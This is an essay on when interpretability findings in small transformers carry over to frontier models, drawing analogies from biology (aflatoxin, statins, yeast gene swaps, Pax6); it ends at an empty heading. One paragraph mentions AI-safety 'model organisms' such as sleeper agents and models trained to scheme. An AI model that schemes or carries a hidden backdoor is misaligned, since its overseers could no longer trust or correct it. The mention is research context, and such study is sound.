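# When do mechanisms found in small models tell us about frontier systems?

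## What does it mean to learn about a large model from a small one?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and nearly all of these models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Developers choose the design, the data and the training procedure, but training determines what the network computes, and nobody writes that computation down. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a network arrives at its output by examining its internal activity and interfering with it.

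Researchers have explained mechanisms most completely in networks that are tiny by current standards. The models that matter most to the public are far larger, and their makers mostly keep them closed. Much of what people believe about the inside of frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time, is therefore inferred from smaller models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes academic groups "studying small open models and hoping their findings generalize". Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the finding and the larger model.

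### Inside a transformer

A transformer's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still often study, has 124 million parameters. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers call the vector at each token's position, as the layers update it, the residual stream.

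Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average another set of vectors, the "values". It adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a rough division of labour in which heads route and combine information across positions while MLPs transform features and often retrieve facts.

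Leaving aside a rescaling step, the residual stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector, and Attn_k and MLP_k are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add to it. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary to get that token's raw score, or logit. A standard function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the components' outputs are added together, researchers can split a logit into the direct contributions of individual heads and MLPs. This would be much harder if each layer overwrote the output of the one before.

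### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example, that the text is in French or that the subject of the sentence is plural. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes while it runs), so pushing the residual stream along that direction strengthens the property's effect on the output. Individual neurons are a poor guide to features because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into a larger set of directions, each meant to represent a single concept. However, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing a request may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

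A mechanism consists of the parts of a system and the interactions between them that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually describe a mechanism in a transformer as a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task. A standard example is the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) trace this task through three steps: some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

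Researchers establish that a component belongs in a circuit by intervening on it. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for example by fixing its output at zero or at its average over many prompts, to see what the network can no longer do. Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a worked case with three runs:

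- The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations.
- The prompt "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome".
- The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the swapped activation carried enough information to change it, and if it doesn't, the relevant information was elsewhere. Researchers repeat the swap over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

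Once they have a candidate circuit, they need to know how much of the behaviour it explains. They choose a metric m for the task; for the John and Mary sentence it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, then define the faithfulness f of a circuit C in a model M as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the average score of the intact model, m(C) is the score after ablating everything outside the circuit, and m(∅) is the score after ablating everything. Suppose the intact model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit on its own 2.9. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the performance that ablating the whole model destroys. Tigges and colleagues set their bar at about this level, accepting a circuit only if it achieved at least 80% of the full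 model's performance.

Faithfulness scores can exceed 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average of 1.01 for circuits of 20 neurons, and explains that this happens when the neurons outside a circuit on balance suppress the predicted token. Scores also depend on the ablation method. The original circuit for the John and Mary task recovered 87% of the logit difference when its discoverers replaced the components outside it with their average activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports systematically lower scores from substituting activations from other prompts instead. Faithfulness scores for a small model and a large one are therefore hard to compare unless both come from the same procedure.

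### From toy models to frontier systems

Toy models are very small networks that researchers train on an artificial task, such as addition on a clock face, so that they can understand the entire network. Small models are trained on ordinary text and have up to a few billion parameters. They include GPT-2 small and most of Pythia, a suite of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released with saved copies from 154 points in training. Large open-weight models are bigger models whose parameters anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. The boundary between small and large is loose, but it falls at roughly eight billion parameters. The frontier systems of late 2026 are the leading models in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. Some closed models are not frontier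 systems. For example, OpenAI keeps the parameters of GPT-4o private, but newer models overtook it long ago.

GPT-2 small differs from frontier systems in design and training as well as size. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLPs. GPT-2 has neither. Deployed systems also go through further training after they have learned to predict text. Tigges and colleagues note that most work on circuits examines models at the end of that first stage.

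The most obvious reason researchers still do most of their detailed work on smaller models is access. Ablation and patching require a model's parameters and activations, which almost nobody outside a few developers has for a frontier system. Chlenski and colleagues tried to compare open and closed models using only what the companies' interfaces return, but they still had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 family, which don't give users token probabilities.

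Computing and storage needs limit the study of large models even when the models are freely available. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a set of interpretability tools, mainly sparse autoencoders and related networks, for the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than one trillion parameters in total to produce it, over thirty times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model contains. Academic groups reach their limits much sooner. Tigges and colleagues left Pythia's models of 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of their search for circuits because of the computation required.

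Interpreting the results also takes human labour. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that understanding the circuits its method exposed in Claude took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method captured a fraction of the total computation. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token. Barez and colleagues consider it still difficult to identify the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, which is what people use frontier systems for. However, difficulty does not rise smoothly with size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six models and finds that models with grouped-query attention concentrate a circuit in one or two heads, while models of comparable size with the older kind of attention spread it out. A large model of the right design may therefore be easier to analyse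 than its parameter count suggests.

Some researchers choose a small model because it is less capable. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small to a white laboratory mouse and holds that well-tested experiments on it "can be easily transferred to most LLMs" because its architecture is representative. It also defends the choice by saying that a much more powerful model might master artificial, "impossible" languages through memory alone and so obscure the result. This second argument weakens the first, because if a larger model would complete the task by memory, the small model's behavior on that task is a doubtful guide to the larger model's, however similar their architectures.

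### Source, target and model organism

Researchers study one system, the source, and draw a conclusion about another, the target. Extrapolation means applying a finding about the source to the target. If the source is GPT-2 small, the target might be a particular Claude model, every large transformer, or language models in general, and evidence that suffices for one of these may not suffice for another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a single model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and observes that nobody has yet said what a representative sample of such models would look like. The models that exist are the ones that companies and laboratories had reasons to build. Extrapolation also raises a logical worry, called the extrapolator's circle, that showing the source is a suitable guide seems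 to require the knowledge of the target that researchers lack.

Biologists have worked under these conditions for a century. Their model organisms are species, such as the fruit fly and the mouse, that they study in depth partly to learn about other species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) distinguishes the range of species an organism can stand in for (its representational scope) from the particular phenomena it is used to represent (its representational target). A mouse may be a good guide to human embryonic development but a bad one to human depression. The distinction applies equally well to networks.

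AI researchers use "model organism", a term borrowed from biology, in two ways. Sometimes it means an ordinarily trained model that many groups study in depth, such as GPT-2 small or Pythia, which is close to the biological meaning. In AI safety it more often means a language model that researchers have trained to show a chosen trait in order to study it. *Three types of model organism* lists, among others, "sleeper agents", which researchers use to stress-test safety training, and models with explicit objectives to scheme. "Planted-behaviour model" is a less ambiguous name for models trained to show a chosen trait. Apart from any difference in size, the planted trait may also differ from the same trait arising on its own.

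### Five claims that might carry over

People who say that a mechanism "generalises" to larger models can mean several different things. At least five claims need separating:

1. A transformer can learn this mechanism.
2. The target contains a component with this function.
3. The target uses the same algorithm for the task.
4. The mechanism accounts for most of the target's behaviour on the task.
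5. Measured quantities, such as a component's position, size or strength, carry over to the target.

One well-understood toy model is enough to establish claim 1. That result can refute an argument that transformers can't do something, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism arises when a model learns from ordinary text.

Claim 2 requires finding the component in the target model, or having strong reason to expect it there. Trott argues that components in two models must at least have the same function to count as the same, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Showing a component's function requires intervening on it. Trott identified heads that direct attention to the immediately preceding token, but he notes that this describes their behaviour and does not yet establish what they contribute to the model's predictions.

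A target model can contain the component and still do the task another way, so claim 3 is separate from the others. Tigges and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm for the John and Mary task in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest did not use one type of head that the others used. They chose tasks simple enough for small models and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. Matching answers are weak evidence that two models do a task the same way. Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each pair of models, they compared how strongly the two favoured one answer, and then how much deleting each sentence of the prompt changed that preference. The median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of deletion, which suggests that models that agree on an answer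 may depend on different parts of the text.

Claim 4, about completeness, can fail even in the small model. Marks and colleagues describe an 86-node circuit that Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, uses to make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. The circuit is a readable algorithm with two pathways, but its faithfulness is 0.21, so most of the model's performance on the task comes from outside the circuit. The researchers deliberately kept the circuit small so that they could label it by hand. A larger model has more components available to do the same job, so a mechanism could be present and active there and still explain only a small share of the performance.

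Claim 5 becomes doubtful soonest when it is applied to quantities. Trott tracked the heads that attend to the preceding token through the training of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each (runs that differ only in their random starting point). The heads appeared at about the same time in all the runs, after roughly two billion tokens. Their position varied, even between seeds of one size, and larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size correlates with model size, at between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. A figure from one small model is therefore a poor estimate for a large model, but a trend over several sizes may give a better estimate.

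Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the next. Showing that a target model uses the same algorithm normally also shows that it contains the relevant components. But researchers can find that an attention head appears at the same point in training in every model without knowing what it does in those models.

The claim that a research tool works on the target model is separate from all five. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says it is uncertain whether techniques from smaller models transfer to frontier systems. A sparse autoencoder might work well on a 27-billion-parameter model and reveal that it solves a task quite differently from GPT-2. A frontier system might also use a mechanism found in a small model even though nobody outside the company can run the tool used to find it.

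## How can findings in one system justify conclusions about another?

Biologists faced this question long before language models existed. They cannot feed people a suspected poison to see whether it causes cancer, so they feed it to animals and draw a conclusion about people. Philosophers of biology have tried to work out when such a conclusion is reasonable, and Daniel Steel devoted his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) to the problem.

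### Simple induction and the extrapolator's circle

The most obvious policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a causal relationship found in one system also holds in another unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Researchers who follow this policy usually require some sign that the two are related, such as both species being mammals. The argument that experiments on GPT-2 small transfer to most language models because its architecture is representative has the same form, but uses architecture rather than ancestry as the sign of relatedness.

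In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that the policy of extrapolating unless a difference is known is most permissive when researchers know least, since somebody who knows nothing about either system also knows of no difference between them. The policy also gives no guidance once a difference is found. Requiring the systems to be closely related does not solve these problems. Rats and mice are close relatives, yet LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, cite cancer tests in which the two species gave the same result for only 70% of chemicals, and for 51% when the tumours had to be at the same site.

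The natural repair is to require evidence that the source and the target share the relevant mechanism. This leads to the extrapolator's circle, which can be set out as an argument:

1. Researchers extrapolate only when they cannot establish a causal claim in the target directly.
2. They may extrapolate only if they know that the source and the target are alike in the respects that matter to the claim.
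3. They can know this only if they already know how the cause produces its effect in the target.
4. If they already know that, they have no need to extrapolate.

It follows that every extrapolation is either unjustified or unnecessary.

LaFollette and Shanks make a version of this argument against animal research. They accept that animals are a good source of hypotheses. Élie Metchnikoff, for example, developed his theory of cellular immunity after watching digestion in the cells of starfish larvae. But they hold that researchers can test a hypothesis about people on an animal only if the animal and humans share causal properties, those properties are causally connected to the one being predicted, and no other difference affects the outcome. They think the last condition usually fails, and that only tests on people could show that it holds.

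LaFollette and Shanks's main evidence is that different mechanisms can perform the same function. Cats, rats, pigs and humans all process the chemical phenol so that they can excrete it. Humans process 80% of it by sulphation and 12% by glucuronidation, while rats process 45% by sulphation and 40% by glucuronidation, and pigs rely almost entirely on glucuronidation. LaFollette and Shanks call inferring a shared mechanism from a shared function "the modeller's functional fallacy". For the same reason, matching answers from two language models are weak evidence that the models share an algorithm. LaFollette and Shanks also use phenol to argue against reasoning from kinship, on the grounds that pigs are closer to us than rats are. Genetic studies now place rodents closer, which weakens that part of the argument.

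Findings in one system may not carry over to another that shares only some of its mechanisms. Suppose one system has mechanisms a, b, c, d and e, and another has a, b, c, x and y. Mechanisms a, b and c will respond alike in both only if they work independently of the mechanisms that differ, and in evolved organisms they often do not.

Nearly all the chemicals known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in rats, which a defender of animal tests might cite as evidence that the tests work. LaFollette and Shanks answer that false positives count too. In one analysis, 19 of 20 chemicals that probably don't cause cancer in humans caused it in rats. If a test is positive for almost every chemical, it will catch the dangerous ones, but a positive result is little evidence that a new chemical is dangerous. A later reply, *Evaluating animal models*, calls their division of animal models into two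 types flawed but grants that the worry about extrapolation remains.

### Comparative process tracing

Steel denies premise 3. He argues that researchers do not need to know the whole causal process in the target, because they can compare it with the source at selected stages, a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the process in the source, stage by stage. They then identify the stages where the two systems are likely to differ in a way that would change the conclusion, and compare the systems at those stages, preferably ones late in the process.

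A late stage can be informative about earlier ones that nobody has observed. Suppose that a cause X produces an outcome Y through a chain of stages, X → A → B → D → Y, and that X affects Y only through D. Then

P(Y | X) = Σ_d P(d | X) × P(Y | d)

Here P(d | X) is the probability that the cause brings D to level d, and P(Y | d) is the probability of the outcome once D is at that level. A and B do not appear in the formula. If the target differs from the source at A or B, the difference either shows up at D or has no effect on Y. Researchers therefore need only compare D and whatever lies between D and Y. This fails if a route from X to Y bypasses D.

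A match at a late stage of a mechanism does not show that the earlier stages are the same in both systems. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that several mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so even correctly extrapolating an effect does not establish which mechanism is at work in the target. Comparing a late stage in a small and a large language model could therefore support a prediction about what the large model will do without showing that it uses the small model's algorithm.

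Steel tolerates differences between source and target partly because he asks for a weaker conclusion than LaFollette and Shanks do. Steel's theorem, as Russo reports it, applies when X promotes Y in rats and none of the routes from X to Y in rats works against the others. X then promotes Y in the human population if and only if the mechanism is undisrupted in at least some people, meaning that no other factor blocks every route. This conclusion would still be true if the effect were much weaker in people or occurred in only a few of them.

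### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce on crops in warm, humid regions. Rats that eat it develop liver cancer. Mice seem to be immune: Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025), in *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*, describe an experiment in which a standard laboratory strain developed no tumours at doses as high as 150,000 parts per billion, whereas 8 parts per billion gave 70% of rainbow trout liver tumours within a year. People who consume aflatoxin have a higher risk of liver cancer, but this correlation could have another cause, and a controlled experiment would be unethical. Researchers therefore had to find out whether people are more like rats or more like mice. They compared the process at these stages:

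1. **Activation.** Liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a highly reactive compound, an epoxide. This happens in all three species. In laboratory tests, mouse liver produced the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat liver and about five times as fast as human liver.
2. **Detoxification.** Other enzymes neutralise the epoxide by attaching it to a molecule called glutathione. Mouse liver does this extremely effectively, while rat and human liver do not.
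3. **DNA damage.** Epoxide that escapes detoxification binds to guanine, one of the four bases of DNA. The resulting complexes, called adducts, form in rat liver and in human cells.
4. **Mutation.** Cells with this damage unusually often replace a guanine-cytosine pair with an adenine-thymine pair. Researchers observed this in living rats and in human cells in a dish.
5. **Cancer.** In rats exposed to aflatoxin, the same mutation appears in activated oncogenes, genes that can drive the growth of tumours. It was absent in unexposed rats.

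Steel concludes that the rat is a better guide to humans than the mouse. Comparing only the activation stage would have suggested that mice were the most vulnerable of the three species. DNA damage reflects both activation and detoxification, so comparing it across species is safer than comparing either stage alone.

*NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation during Initiation* describes an intervention that supports this account. Mice become sensitive to aflatoxin's toxic effects on the liver when researchers disable the gene for one of the main detoxifying enzymes. The experiment is the same kind as an ablation in a neural network, although it tested for liver damage, not cancer.

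The example is less convincing about the size of the effect. Steel notes that rats had substantially fewer adducts than humans, which Trott takes to suggest that the effect in rats is a lower bound for the effect in people. But Trott cautions that the rat measurements came from living animals and the human ones from cells in a dish, so one would want to see rat cells in a dish as well. Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, treating cultured liver cells from all three species with the same two concentrations of aflatoxin. According to *Aflatoxin B1*, a recent review, the rat cells had the most adducts, so the supposed lower bound does not hold in a like-for-like test. However, Eaton and colleagues warn that gene activity in liver cells can change substantially once they are cultured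 outside the liver. The conclusion that aflatoxin is dangerous to people is much more secure than any estimate of how dangerous it is compared with its effect on rats.

### Knowing where to look

Process tracing depends on knowing which stages to compare, and researchers took a long time to learn this for aflatoxin. In *A Comparative Study on Aflatoxin B1 Metabolism in Mice and Rats* (1971), Steyn, Pitout and Purchase found that mice converted aflatoxin into three unidentified fluorescent compounds that rats did not produce, and they discussed this difference as a possible reason for the mouse's resistance. The difference was real, but toxicologists now attribute the resistance mainly to detoxification by glutathione. Eaton and colleagues count nearly 8,000 publications on how animals and people process aflatoxin.

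This reasoning may still be circular, because researchers now need to know where the target is likely to differ before they have studied it. The aflatoxin case suggests a partial answer, since much of that knowledge came from comparing rats with mice. When two accessible systems respond differently to the same treatment, researchers can find out which stage is responsible and then examine that stage in the target. They need some access to the target, but far less than premise 3 requires.

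Even when two systems share a mechanism, an inference from one to the other can fail because of a mechanism that exists only in the target. In 2006 six volunteers received TGN1412, a drug that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The drug had been safe in monkeys, in which the outer part of the receptor is identical to the human one, and the volunteers received one five-hundredth of the highest dose that had caused the monkeys no harm. All six became gravely ill from a runaway immune reaction. Parkkinen and Williamson, in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, cite a later explanation that the type of cell that drove the reaction carries CD28 in humans but not in monkeys. They use the term "masking" for the general problem, in which another mechanism in the target cancels or changes the effect of the shared one. A large language model could likewise contain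 a small model's circuit together with others that override it.

### Four strategies and the discovery of statins

Parkkinen and Williamson treat process tracing as one of four strategies for extrapolating from animals to people.

| Strategy | Reasoning | Knowledge of the target required |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerative induction | Many species respond in the same way, so humans probably do too | None |
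| Comparative process tracing | The critical stages match, so the outcome should match | Measurements of those stages |
| Phylogenetic reasoning | Related species share a trait, so their common ancestor probably had it and the target probably inherited it | Its place in the evolutionary tree |
| Robustness analysis | Species that differ in many ways respond alike, so the response does not depend on the peculiarities of any one of them | Enough about its mechanisms to rule out masking |

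Research on atherosclerosis, the thickening and hardening of artery walls that leads to heart disease, illustrates these strategies. An experiment published in 1913 showed that feeding rabbits cholesterol gave them the condition. Researchers later repeated the result in several other species, though not in rats or dogs. At the time, nobody knew enough about the disease to compare its mechanisms across species.

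Robustness analysis gets more out of the same results than enumerative induction because it takes into account how different the responding species are, not just how many there are. Suppose that each of three species has a 30% chance of being misleading about humans. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the errors all have the same source, it remains 30%. The different sizes of Pythia share a design and training data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among models from unrelated developers. Explaining why rats and dogs did not respond may also reveal a mechanism that could be at work in people.

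Although rats were a good guide to aflatoxin, they were such a poor guide to statins that these drugs, which now lower cholesterol in millions of people, nearly failed. Statins block an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol. Akira Endo and his colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated the first one, compactin, in 1972. It worked well in cell cultures but had almost no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and Sankyo effectively dropped it. Endo kept studying how it worked and found that rat livers compensate by producing more of the enzyme. This implied that compactin should work in species that do not compensate in this way, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys.

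Yeast served a narrower purpose, which was to show how cells respond to statins. It has no blood or arteries, but it shares with humans much of the chemical pathway that produces cholesterol, although in yeast the pathway produces ergosterol instead. In a 2013 experiment described by Parkkinen and Williamson, Maciejak and colleagues gave four statins to yeast strains that carried either a yeast version or the human version of the enzyme that statins target. The strains increased the activity of many genes, both inside and outside the pathway, and experiments on human cells confirmed the result. The shared ancestry of yeast and humans was reason enough to expect similar components, but not to make a prediction about heart attacks.

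Parkkinen and Williamson explain why combining evidence works better than relying on any one strategy. They hold that establishing that A causes B normally requires showing both that A and B are correlated and that some mechanism links them. A third factor may account for the correlation, and a mechanism's effect may be masked. Aflatoxin researchers had firm evidence of causation in rats but only a correlation in people, which was open to doubt. Neither finding would have been enough by itself, but the matching stages of the mechanism in rats and people connected them.

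Howick and colleagues were more pessimistic, arguing in 2013 that biological mechanisms are too complex, and interact too unpredictably, for knowledge of them to support most extrapolations. Parkkinen and Williamson agree that mechanisms alone often fail to predict the result of a treatment, but reply that the objection applies much more strongly to some claims than others. How strongly a drug binds to a molecule is relatively easy to extrapolate, while an outcome for the whole organism is harder, and its exact size or timing is harder still.

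### Specimens, representations and convenient animals

Whether a species is a good basis for extrapolation also depends on why researchers are studying it. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a model organism. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, hold that a model organism is a specimen of a larger class. They contrast it with equations for predator and prey numbers, which a scientist builds to resemble real populations in chosen ways. A fruit fly is itself a sexually reproducing organism, and researchers generalise from it to others in that class much as they would from a sample.

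On one view, a finding in one system justifies conclusions about others in its class if there is evidence that the class is uniform in the relevant respect. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley discovered how nerve impulses work mainly by studying the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They suggested that the mechanism was widespread, citing earlier studies that had found similar effects of sodium and potassium on nerves and other excitable tissues in frogs, crustaceans and other organisms. Common descent can also supply the evidence. Nobody can measure the metabolism of the colossal squid, which lives in the deep sea, so biologists estimated it from smaller species in the same family. Reasoning from common descent is strongest for basic traits, which evolution tends to preserve. Language models do not inherit their mechanisms in this way, so anyone who treats a small model as a specimen of a wider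 class needs a different reason to expect uniformity.

Ankeny and Leonelli (2010) reserve the term "model organism" for species that researchers have standardised and use for comparison across biology. They regard a model organism as a representation of other species, and they distinguish its scope from its target. On this view, researchers can combine many findings about one species because a community works on the same strains with shared databases and methods. In their book *Model Organisms* (2020), Ankeny and Leonelli write that any claim that a finding extends to other species still "requires empirical justification in any particular case".

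The physiologist August Krogh gave a more practical criterion, now called Krogh's principle, that for many problems there is some animal in which they can be studied most conveniently. He studied the lungs of the tortoise because its windpipe divides high in the neck, which made it easier to examine each lung separately. Convenience is a good reason to start with an animal, but it isn't evidence that other animals are similar. The squid's nerve fibre was also convenient because it is unusually large, but the case for generalising from it rested on evidence from other species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal to class deep neural networks as Krogh organisms when scientists use them to study animal minds, on the grounds that there is no principled basis for extending the results to any specific group of animals.

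These views don't specify how closely a model has to match its target. *Exemplary and Surrogate Models* (Bolker, 2009) distinguishes exemplars, which represent a larger group and so have to be typical of it, from surrogates, which stand in for one specific target and so have to respond to interventions as it would. Zebrafish are exemplars of vertebrate development, and rodents in medical research are often surrogates for humans. GPT-2 small might be a reasonable exemplar of transformers but a poor surrogate for a particular Claude model, for instance if a researcher wants to predict the effect of suppressing a certain feature in that Claude model.

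Kaplan (2025), in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists choose animals for cost, convenience and convention, and rarely for how well they represent other species. They often adopt a species from another field because it has a record of success and the methods already exist. Kaplan concludes that many neuroscience studies are a weak basis for extrapolation. GPT-2 small owes much of its popularity to similar advantages. Kaplan recommends paying closer attention to comparisons between species and to how they evolved. For language models, the equivalent would be to compare a range of models on the behaviour in question before choosing one to study in depth.

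## Which biological mechanisms are shared across species, and why?

Some mechanisms have changed so little in a billion years that a human gene can work inside a yeast cell. Others have changed almost completely but still produce the same result. A mechanism's function is what it achieves, such as starting cell division at the right time. Its algorithm is the arrangement of steps that achieves this, and its parts are the genes, proteins or cells that carry them out. Evolution can preserve any of these while changing the others.

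### A human gene in a yeast cell

Fission yeast is a single-celled fungus that grows to a certain length and then divides in two. In his Nobel lecture, *Cyclin Dependent Kinases and Cell Cycle Control*, Nurse (2001) describes how his laboratory found that one gene, cdc2, acts twice in this cycle, first to start copying the cell's DNA and later to start separating the copies. The laboratory had mutant yeast that cannot divide at higher temperatures because their cdc2 stops working.

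Nurse's colleague Melanie Lee looked for a human counterpart to cdc2, first by searching for human genes with a similar sequence. She found genes for protein kinases, enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. But humans have at least 500 protein kinases, and she could not tell which one it was. She then searched by function, introducing a large collection of human genes into the mutant yeast and picking out the cells that could divide again. Lee and Nurse (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, reported that one human gene rescued the mutants. Cells that later lost the human gene stopped dividing and grew abnormally long. The human and yeast proteins are 63% identical, although the two lineages separated between 1 and 1.5 billion years ago.

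The rescue showed that the human protein can do this job in yeast, but not that it does the job in people. Lee and Nurse concluded only that "elements of the mechanism" were probably the same. Researchers soon found support in animals when they purified the factor that pushes frog eggs into division and identified one of its two proteins as a counterpart of the yeast protein. However, Nurse notes that animals use a different kinase of the same type to start copying their DNA, so the human gene does not do everything in people that it can do in yeast.

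### Which genes can replace their yeast counterparts?

Edward Marcotte's group at the University of Texas at Austin tried this kind of swap on hundreds of genes that baker's yeast cannot grow without and that have exactly one human counterpart. The group disabled each yeast gene and checked whether the human version restored growth. It did for 176 of the 414 genes that gave a clear result, or 43%. Adding cases that other researchers had already published brought the total to 200 out of 424, which is the source of the usual figure of 47%.

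The group then tested how well 104 properties of the genes predicted success. Sequence similarity was informative mainly when the two proteins shared more than 50% or less than 20% of their amino acids, but most pairs fell in between. The best predictor was the gene's module. UT Austin's *Partly Human Yeast Show a Common Ancestor's Lasting Legacy* (2015) defines a module as a group of genes that together do something useful. In the pathway that makes sterols, which let researchers study statins in yeast, 17 of 19 human genes worked. The group also tested 13 genes from three protein complexes, two of which start the copying of DNA, and none worked. A statistical model that combined several properties scored 0.825 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, which means it would rank a gene that worked above one that failed about 82% of the time.

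The proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins, helps explain why some human parts fail in yeast. Human versions worked for 21 of the 28 components tested, and the failures were concentrated in parts that touch one another. Every testable component of one ring, the alpha ring, worked, while most of the neighbouring beta ring failed. Changing a single amino acid made one of the failed beta components work, even when the researchers also disabled its ability to cut proteins. The original human version therefore probably failed because it did not fit among the yeast components, so a failed swap is weak evidence that a part's function has changed.

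The 47% covers only essential genes with a single counterpart. Many genes have been duplicated since yeast and humans diverged, and the copies may now have different functions. Laurent, Garge and colleagues (2020) extended the tests to such genes in *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence between paralogs* and found that the human copies differ in function. In two cases, even in the sterol pathway, only one of two human copies could replace the yeast gene.

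### Eyes on a fly's wing

Fruit flies with a damaged *eyeless* gene have small eyes or none. Damage to Pax6, the counterpart gene in mice and humans, also causes small or missing eyes. The fly and mammalian proteins are 94% identical in one of their two DNA-binding regions and 90% identical in the other.

In *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995) switched on the *eyeless* gene in parts of the fly larva that normally become wings, legs and antennae. They crossed flies that produce an activating protein in those tissues with flies carrying a copy of *eyeless* that responds to it. Of about 20 lines they tried, only three produced adults healthy enough to study in detail. In the main line, every fly grew extra eyes. One eye on a wing had about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal eye. Early evidence suggested that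 the extra eyes' light-sensitive cells reacted to light, but it was unknown whether the eyes were connected to the right parts of the brain.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the mouse gene. The flies again grew extra eyes, which had facets like normal fly eyes. The mouse gene could start eye development, but the fly's own genes determined what kind of eye grew. Assuming that flies have at least 17,000 genes and that about 15% are active in the developing eye, Halder and colleagues estimated that more than 2,500 genes take part in building it. They proposed that *eyeless* controls all of these directly or indirectly, although they had not traced most of the links.

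Pax6 from other animals does not always work in flies. In *Cloning and Functional Analysis of Pax6 from the Hydrothermal Vent Tubeworm*, the mouse gene fully restored the eyes of *eyeless* mutants, while the tubeworm gene did not restore them and killed the flies before they emerged as adults. Tubeworms are more closely related to flies than mice are, so if relatedness alone determined whether the gene worked, the tubeworm gene should have worked better.

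### Why do some mechanisms persist?

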